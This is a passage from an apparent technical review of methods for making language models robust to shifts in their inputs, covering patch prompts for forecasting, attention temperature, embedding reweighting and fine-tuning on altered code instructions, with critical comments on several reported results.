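PatchInstruct beat the plain prompt in 12 of the 14 combinations of dataset and forecast length, but it's doubtful that the patches were the reason. A series of 96 values gives 94 patches of three values each, so the model would have to write out 282 numbers to list them. Yet Bumb and colleagues report only 80 output tokens for one-step weather forecasts, the same as for the plain prompt. Either the model didn't list the patches or the token count excludes them. If the model didn't list them, the gain came from something else in the instructions or from chance.

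A decomposition prompt instructs the model to split each value into a trend and a remainder before forming patches, so a value of 23 with a trend of 20 has a remainder of 3. This prompt had the lowest error of five patch prompts for weather one and three steps ahead, but the highest for both datasets at six steps. Such differences may not mean much, because two of the five prompts gave almost identical instructions but had errors of 0.078 and 0.056 on weather at six steps.

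Adding the five most similar past stretches of data to the prompt also had mixed effects. The error fell from 0.067 to 0.051 for weather forecasts two steps ahead but rose from 1.88 to 3.39 for traffic forecasts five steps ahead. None of these experiments added noise or a deliberate shift, so they don't show whether patches make a model more robust. They also didn't include the smoothing filters that Park and colleagues tried.

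### Adjusting attention

Some remedies leave both the weights and the input alone. A model calculates a score for each earlier token and converts the scores s to attention weights with

weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

Here τ is the attention temperature, which is separate from the sampling temperature. A higher τ spreads attention more evenly. For example, with scores of 2 and 0, τ = 1 gives attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12, while τ = 2 gives 0.73 and 0.27.

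Demir and Doğan calculated the best temperature for the linear regression task they used to study in-context learning. In their simplified model, the expected squared error has the form P/τ² − Q/τ + R, where P, Q and R depend on the weights and the test data. It is lowest at τ = 2P/Q. If the inputs and coefficients had variance 1 in training and have variances a and b in use, the best temperature is approximately

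τ ≈ a + (σ²/b + a × d) / l

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of inputs and l is the number of examples, counting the question. With d = 10, l = 100, a = b = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the best temperature is about 1.1. Doubling the input variance raises it to 2.2. Raising the noise variance to 10 instead gives 1.2, and that effect fades as the prompt gets longer.

The result assumes normally distributed data, many inputs and examples, an approximate form of attention, and a model without the other layers found in real language models. In this setting, changing the temperature τ only scales the prediction up or down. If the variance of every input doubles, the model's predictions become about twice as large as they should be, and setting τ = 2 halves them. If only some inputs change, no single temperature fully corrects the error.

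Demir and Doğan also tested Llama2-7B on science questions, using prompts in which some examples had wrong but related answers. Adjusting the temperature improved the model's accuracy, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers. They estimated a suitable temperature from the ratio of the variance of the attention scores to their mean. This requires access to the model's internal calculations, which most commercial services don't provide.

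### Reweighting embeddings

Syed and Khan (2026), in *Rethinking Test-Time Training*, instead reweight the embeddings from a frozen encoder. Their experiments use images, not text. The classifier averages the embeddings of a few labelled images of each class to form a prototype, then assigns a new image to the class with the most similar prototype. Exponential tilting changes how much each labelled image counts:

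new weight = old weight × exp(λs) / Z

The score s measures how well the embedding fits the task, λ controls the strength of the change, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. For example, s can be the log of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. With this score, λ = 1 and equal starting weights, two images with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Among all reweightings with the same average score, this one is closest to the original weights in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

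On CIFAR-FS, a five-way image task, tilting raised accuracy from 82.5% to 83.8% with eight labelled images per class. Syed and Khan report the best λ for each number of images, so the reported improvement may be slightly too high.

The result with one image per class is harder to believe. A weighted average of one embedding is the same embedding, so reweighting the labelled images can't change the prototype. Yet the paper reports a gain from 53.9% to 55.5% in one table and to 60.5% in another. If 55.5% is right, a simple nearest-neighbour method did better, with 58.2%.

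### Fine-tuning on altered data

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, fine-tuned small code models of 1 to 7 billion weights on about 30,000 programming instructions, to which they had added the kinds of changes that cause trouble, such as typos, synonyms and changes of tense. The table shows the average share of Python problems that six model versions solved on their first attempt.

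| Training | Clean instructions | Altered instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 30.9% | 26.3% |
| Fine-tuned on altered data | 29.9% | 26.8% |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy on altered instructions by about 20 points, far more than any rewriting method above. Nearly all of this gain came from training on ordinary clean data. Altering the training data raised accuracy on altered instructions by only another half a point and lowered it on clean ones by one point.

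Liu and colleagues emphasise relative degradation, the share of clean accuracy lost on altered inputs. On average, it fell from 12.8% with clean training data to 8.2% with altered data. Part of that improvement comes from lower accuracy on clean inputs, which makes the drop look smaller. On altered instructions, training with altered data raised CodeLlama-7B's score from 25.4% to 29.3% but lowered DeepSeek-Coder's from 45.2% to 42.4%. They found the best balance when 50% to 70% of the training examples contained edits.

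More general training can also make models less sensitive to wording. *Beyond Compression* (2026) tested models on three paraphrases of each mathematics problem, with 16 attempts at each. Before the later stages of its developers' training, Qwen3-4B solved all three versions of 26% of the problems. Afterwards, it solved all three versions of 84%. For a 7-billion-weight DeepSeekMath model, the share rose only from 5% to 20%.

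Training doesn't protect against every change, as the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity to JSON showed.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Access needed | Labelled data | Model calls per input | Shift it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context rewriting | Text in and out, plus a rewriting model | None from the new data; 16 unlabelled texts from the old | 4 rewrites and 5 predictions | Style and source of text |
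| Paraphrase voting | Text in and out | None, or a few solved problems to guide the paraphrases | 2 to 40 answers, plus paraphrasing | Wording |
| Input adaptation for code | Model's uncertainty; internal representation for the faster version | None for adapting the input | Many, depending on the search | Coding style |
| Patch and decomposition prompts | Text in and out | Only the history of the series | 1 | None tested |
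| Attention temperature | Attention calculations | Examples in the prompt | 1, plus measuring the scores | Spread of inputs; noisy examples |
| Exponential tilting | Embeddings and classifier | 1 to 16 images per class in the tests | 1 | New image classes and sources |
| Fine-tuning on altered data | Weights | About 30,000 examples in the code study | 1 after training | Edits like those in training |

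Of the earlier remedies, noise injection needs only control of the prompt, while recentring and non-standard tokenisation need more access.

For a frozen model behind a commercial interface, the realistic choices are rewriting, voting and better prompts. They suit occasional shifts in wording, especially with a weaker model that has room to improve. Fine-tuning is more attractive when the same shift keeps returning and labelled examples are available. Most of its cost is upfront, whereas voting over five answers costs about five times as much per question as a single answer. Test-time training, which updates the weights during use, can adapt to a new task from few examples, but it also needs access to the weights and can be sensitive to training settings.

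### What an input change cannot supply

Training is also necessary under concept shift if the prompt cannot hold enough evidence of the new relation between inputs and outputs, because even a perfect model could not infer that relation from too little evidence.

Take Michel's yes-or-no task in which every label flips, and treat the versions before and after the flip as two possible worlds. The same frozen model serves both worlds, and its prompt contains no evidence about which world it is in. Any rewriting, added noise or voting then works only from the input, the fixed weights and random numbers. All three have the same distribution in both worlds, so the outputs do too. A method that is right 90% of the time in one world must be right 10% of the time in the other:

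accuracy in world 1 + accuracy in world 2 = 1

This argument also applies to a separate rewriting model, unless its own training included something about the new relation. It applies to adjusting the attention temperature too, because that only changes how the model uses information it already has.

One reliable labelled example in the prompt could settle which world is the real one, but harder cases need more. Each yes-or-no label can at best halve the number of possible rules, so identifying one rule among 1,000 can require at least ten labels. The model must also be able to infer the rule from those labels, and in-context learning does not guarantee that it can.

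In forecasting, the history supplies evidence of a shift only after the process has changed. If a bakery gets a smaller oven tomorrow, its past sales contain no sign of the new limit, and adding noise to them or smoothing them won't reveal it. A sentence about the oven in the prompt could give the model that information.
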